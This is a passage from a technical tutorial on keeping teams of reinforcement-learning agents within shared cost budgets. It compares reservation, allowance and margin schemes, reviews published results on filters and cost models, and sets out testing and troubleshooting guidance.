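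One solution is for agents to reserve units before they act. The account handles requests one at a time and subtracts each amount immediately, so the first five agents get a unit and the other five have to wait. When an agent doesn't know how many units a job will use, it has to reserve the maximum. If a job usually uses 1 unit but could use 3, a balance of 5 allows only one job to start. The unused units return to the account when the job finishes, but a job that crashes may never return them. The account could release old reservations automatically, but if the job is merely slow, two agents may then spend the same units.

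The account can instead lend each agent a small allowance to spend without requesting approval. Total loans never exceed the budget, so the limit holds even if messages stop. But an agent may run out when the account is empty and the other nine agents still hold 2 units each, leaving 18 units that it cannot use.

The third option is to hold back a margin. If agents act only when the balance is at least 10, they can all spend 1 unit at once without exceeding the budget. If their readings are one step old, the agents may have spent 10 units since, so the threshold has to be 20.

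| Method, for ten agents and actions that cost 1 | Communication | Most slack left when an agent has to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve before acting | One request per action | 0 if costs are known |
| Allowances of 2 units | One request per two actions | 18 |
| Margin, current readings | Agents only read the balance | 9 |
| Margin, readings one step old | Agents only read the balance | 19 |

A margin of 9 units is less than 1% of a limit of 1,000, but it is too large for a limit of 12 because it would take up three quarters of it. Reservations suit small budgets and actions that each use a lot of the budget. Allowances are better when actions are frequent and each uses little, or when agents sometimes lose contact.

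### A filter that acts after the budget is gone

The filter in Silva's system blocks costly actions only once a budget has reached zero. As the algorithm is written, it checks all five agents against the same balance and subtracts their costs afterwards. With one restore left, all five agents could each restore a machine, for a total of 54, four over the limit. Silva therefore reports how often the agents complied and doesn't claim to prove that they always will.

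The main results come from three training seeds per learned method. C-MAPPO-GAT is a simpler constrained design with the same kind of multiplier, and MAPPO-GAT is unconstrained.

| Policy | Average return | Average restores (limit 50) | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | −6,792 | 0 | 0% |
| Random actions | −5,149 | 426.1 | 100% |
| MAPPO-GAT | −3,979 | 355.4 | 100% |
| C-MAPPO-GAT | −6,992 | 15.5 | 0.3% |
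| ACD³-GAT | −8,144 | 48.2 | 13.8% |

C-MAPPO-GAT stayed within the limit in all but 2 of 600 episodes, and Silva argues that this is worth the lower return. But agents that never act always stay within the limit and get a better return. C-MAPPO-GAT left about 69% of the restore budget unused, so a shortage of restores doesn't explain its poor performance.

Silva also tested a stronger filter on the trained ACD³-GAT agents. A model predicts the chance that the team will break a budget within the next 100 steps. The filter rejects an action if the predicted chance of breaking the restore budget is above 5%, or if the action would immediately exceed any budget. Over 100 episodes, the team broke the restore budget 5% of the time.

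The results for a second budget, 20 firewall changes per episode, don't fit this description. The team averaged 105.2 changes and broke the limit in 31% of episodes. If the filter worked as described, five agents acting at once could make at most 24 changes. Even if each agent had its own account of 20, the total could not exceed 100. Either the filter or the firewall account must have failed, and testing the filter by itself would probably have revealed the failure.

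### Keeping enough for later

An action that fits within the remaining budget can still lead to a state from which every available action would exceed it. For example, a robot may have enough charge to reach the far end of a warehouse but not enough to return. The filter should therefore also account for how much of the budget later actions will use.

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, work this out for a single agent. Their policy takes the remaining budget δ as an input, so the agent can be bold when much is left and careful when little is. For each action a in state s, they estimate Q(s, a), the lowest expected cost from now on if the agent takes that action and then does everything it can to save. The agent may take the action only if

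Q(s, a) ≤ δ

If nothing is random, a running account of the remaining budget is enough. If outcomes are random, the agent can reach a state where no action is permitted. Suppose it has 5 units, and an action uses 1 and then leads, with equal probability, to a state that needs at least 2 more units or one that needs at least 6. The lowest expected total is 1 + (2 + 6)/2 = 5 units, so the agent may take the action. It then has 4 units left, which is too few if it reaches the second state.

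Brahmanage and Kumar replace the ordinary account with a "soft" one. After each step, the new balance is

δ′ = V(s′) + (δ − Q(s, a)) / γ

where V(s′) is the lowest expected cost from the new state s′ and γ is the discount factor. The agent gets what the new state requires, plus whatever was spare before. In the example nothing was spare, so the balance becomes 2 in the good case and 6 in the bad one. The agent always has a permitted action, and they prove that its expected cost stays within the limit. But its actual total is 3 units half the time and 7 the other half, so it exceeds 5 in half of all runs. A limit that must hold in every run would need the lowest worst-case cost in place of the lowest expected cost.

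The agent learns entirely from recorded data. The algorithm first learns Q from the costs alone. It then attaches a random feasible budget to each recorded step, so one policy learns to act under many budgets without a multiplier.

In a small grid world without noise, this matched the best possible policy, and with noise it earned slightly less. On 38 standard tasks, the average cost was 57%, 67% and 81% of the limit in the three task groups. Individual results varied far more. On one navigation task, the mean cost was 79% of the limit and the standard deviation 210%, so some runs must have exceeded the limit by a wide margin.

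Brahmanage and Kumar also trained a policy on historical ship tracks from the Singapore Strait. It completed 88% of voyages, compared with 73% for the next best method. It came too close to other ships slightly less often than the human navigators did (26% against 30%), but all the other learned methods did better on this measure.

With several agents, the spare amount creates the same problem as the balance of 5. Suppose two robots share 6 units and each needs 2 to get home. That leaves 2 to spare, but if each robot uses 2 extra units, the team ends up 2 short. The robots would have to reserve spare units like any others.

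ACD³-GAT also gives every agent the unused fraction of each budget as an input. Its violation rate is still 13.8%, which shows that agents need a sound check even when they know how much budget remains.

### Costs that the model has never seen

A filter or policy that relies on predicted costs is only as reliable as those predictions. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, train agents mostly on episodes simulated by a learned model of the environment, so the agents need much less real experience. The model predicts each agent's cost, and a single multiplier for the whole team is adjusted using the cost measured in real episodes. After 100,000 steps for each method, theirs had a lower cost than both MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian in 23 of 24 StarCraft settings, where the cost is mainly the number of units lost. However, it met only 5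 of the 12 limits that allowed some losses, and none of the limits that allowed no losses.

In 17 of 18 runs, the model underestimated the cost, by about a third in the two settings for which Shmueli and Shperberg give a figure. They also derive a safety margin to make up for the model's errors, but it is useless in practice. If the model's average error in predicting the next state is above 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1, the margin is larger than any gap that could occur.

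They therefore set the multiplier from measured cost. They prove that over K updates, the average overrun is at most

(rise in the multiplier) / (step size × K)

The formula guarantees that the long-run average cost is within the limit if the multiplier levels off, but not if the multiplier keeps climbing at a steady rate.

An example from Shmueli and Shperberg shows how this can happen. An agent chooses between a safe action with no reward and no cost and a dangerous action with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The budget is zero. The dangerous event never appeared in the model's training data, so the model predicts no cost for either action. In training, the dangerous action is then worth

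1 − λ · 0 = 1

at any multiplier λ. The agent always chooses it, the meter records a cost of 1 each time, and λ rises forever without changing anything. A filter that used the same model would approve the action every time.

Designers should therefore base the filter's upper bounds on engineering knowledge or direct measurement where they can. They also need to check the cost model on rare events specifically, because a model that never predicts an accident is still right almost all the time. Shmueli and Shperberg have not yet measured how often their model predicts the steps on which a unit is lost. They say that systems that can't tolerate a single violation also need a filter.

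A high multiplier can even increase the cost. The table compares several ways of setting the multiplier in one StarCraft battle with eight units on each side. Results are averages over three runs.

| Multiplier | Cost (at most 8) | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Adjusted from predicted cost, ended at 0.22 | 2.49 | 95% |
| Adjusted from measured cost, ended at 0.54 | 2.05 | 95% |
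| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 8.00 | 0% |

With the multiplier at 5, the agents avoided fighting. They still incurred the maximum cost of 8, because a battle that ends with enemies alive also counts the surviving units as a cost. A controller that reacted strongly to the current overrun pushed the multiplier past 8 within 600 steps, and again the agents stopped fighting and the cost stayed at its maximum.

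Faulty readings can make a team less safe even when the cost model is good. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, find that a few agents acting on false observations can raise the whole team's safety cost while its reward stays about the same. An operator who watches only the reward would miss this, so the safety cost needs to be measured separately, preferably without relying on the agents' observations.

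### A test procedure

A single result, such as "welfare 67.6, limit met", is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Three comparisons are useful:

1. **An equal split**, with a fixed limit for each agent. A more complicated method should at least beat this.
2. **The same agents without communication.** If nothing changes, the messages aren't contributing anything.
3. **A central solution**, either the exact optimum or a controller that can see the total.

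For the three learners, a welfare of 67.6 closes 84% of the gap between the equal split (60) and the central solution (69).

Shmueli and Shperberg made the second comparison on simulated robots whose joints belong to different agents, with a limit of 25 on the cost of moving too fast. Switching off messages during operation made little difference on one four-legged robot. On a two-legged robot, switching them off cut the average reward from 2,527 to 982 and raised the average cost from 16.6 to 64.4. The standard deviation of that cost was 103.8 over three runs, which is only possible if one run averaged about 184 and the other two were well within the limit. Researchers should therefore report results for each training run as well as the average.

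The result also depends on when the test is run. On another four-legged robot, the average cost was 17.4 after a million steps, below the limit of 25, but it had been 82.9 just 200,000 steps earlier. A learner that keeps training during operation therefore needs regular tests.

Each test should report at least four quantities:

- the total cost, compared with the limit;
- the tail cost, such as the average of the worst 5% of runs;
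- the slack, because a method may earn more simply by using budget that another leaves unused;
- each agent's share of the budget, and any demand it has postponed.

The tester should then vary the number of agents, and vary their demand from just below the limit, where the price ought to fall to zero, to several times the limit. The tests should include a case where one agent suddenly needs twice as much as usual. They should also include a case where all agents need the resource at the same moment, since a margin calculated for independent agents may fail then.

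The filter needs a separate test with agents that try to spend at every step, which need no training. If the total ever exceeds the limit, the fault lies in the filter or the account. The test should cover a nearly empty account, late readings and lost messages.

### How many runs are enough

If a system breaks its limit with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%, so 300 runs without a violation show only that the rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. If each run stands for one day, a 1% rate means three or four violations a year. In general, n runs without a violation show that the rate is below about 3/n, so showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such runs.

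Silva tested C-MAPPO-GAT on unfamiliar network layouts and found no violations in 120 episodes, but the true violation rate could still be 2.5%. The main test had 2 violations in 600 episodes, which is consistent with a rate of about 1%.

These figures apply only to the policies and conditions tested, and they provide little evidence about what would happen if the designer trained the agents again. If one training run in four produced an unsafe team, three runs would all produce safe teams 42% of the time. A proof that the filter keeps spending within the budget gives stronger assurance than any number of runs without a violation, provided the meter and the upper bounds are correct.

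### From symptom to likely cause

The table lists common failures and what to check first.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| The multiplier is at its ceiling and cost is still too high | The ceiling is too low, or the agents can't meet their needs within the limit | Raise the ceiling; compare the limit with the least the agents need |
| The multiplier keeps rising but behaviour doesn't change | The cost model misses the costly event | Compare predicted and metered cost for that event |
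| Output falls while the limit is met with plenty of slack | The price or the margin is too high, or idle agents hold unused allowances | Compare with agents that never act; lower the price |
| The limit is met but unfinished work piles up | The agents are postponing their demand | Measure the backlog and each agent's share |
| One agent uses most of the budget | It needs the most, reports larger rewards, learned faster or ignores the price | Compare what another unit is worth to each agent |
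| Average cost is within the limit but many runs exceed it | The multiplier controls only the average | Add a filter, or plan for less than the limit |
| The total goes slightly over just as the account runs out | Several agents spend the same balance, or their readings are old | Test with all agents spending at once |
| Total use swings between far too much and far too little | The price changes too fast, or no single price gives the right behaviour | Reduce the step size; if the swings continue, look for a duality gap |
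| Small groups keep to the limit but large ones don't | Each agent feels only part of the penalty, or the price step is too large for the group | Check the penalty for one extra unit of an agent's own use |
| Cost rises while reward stays the same | Some agents are acting on faulty readings | Compare their observations with independent sensors |
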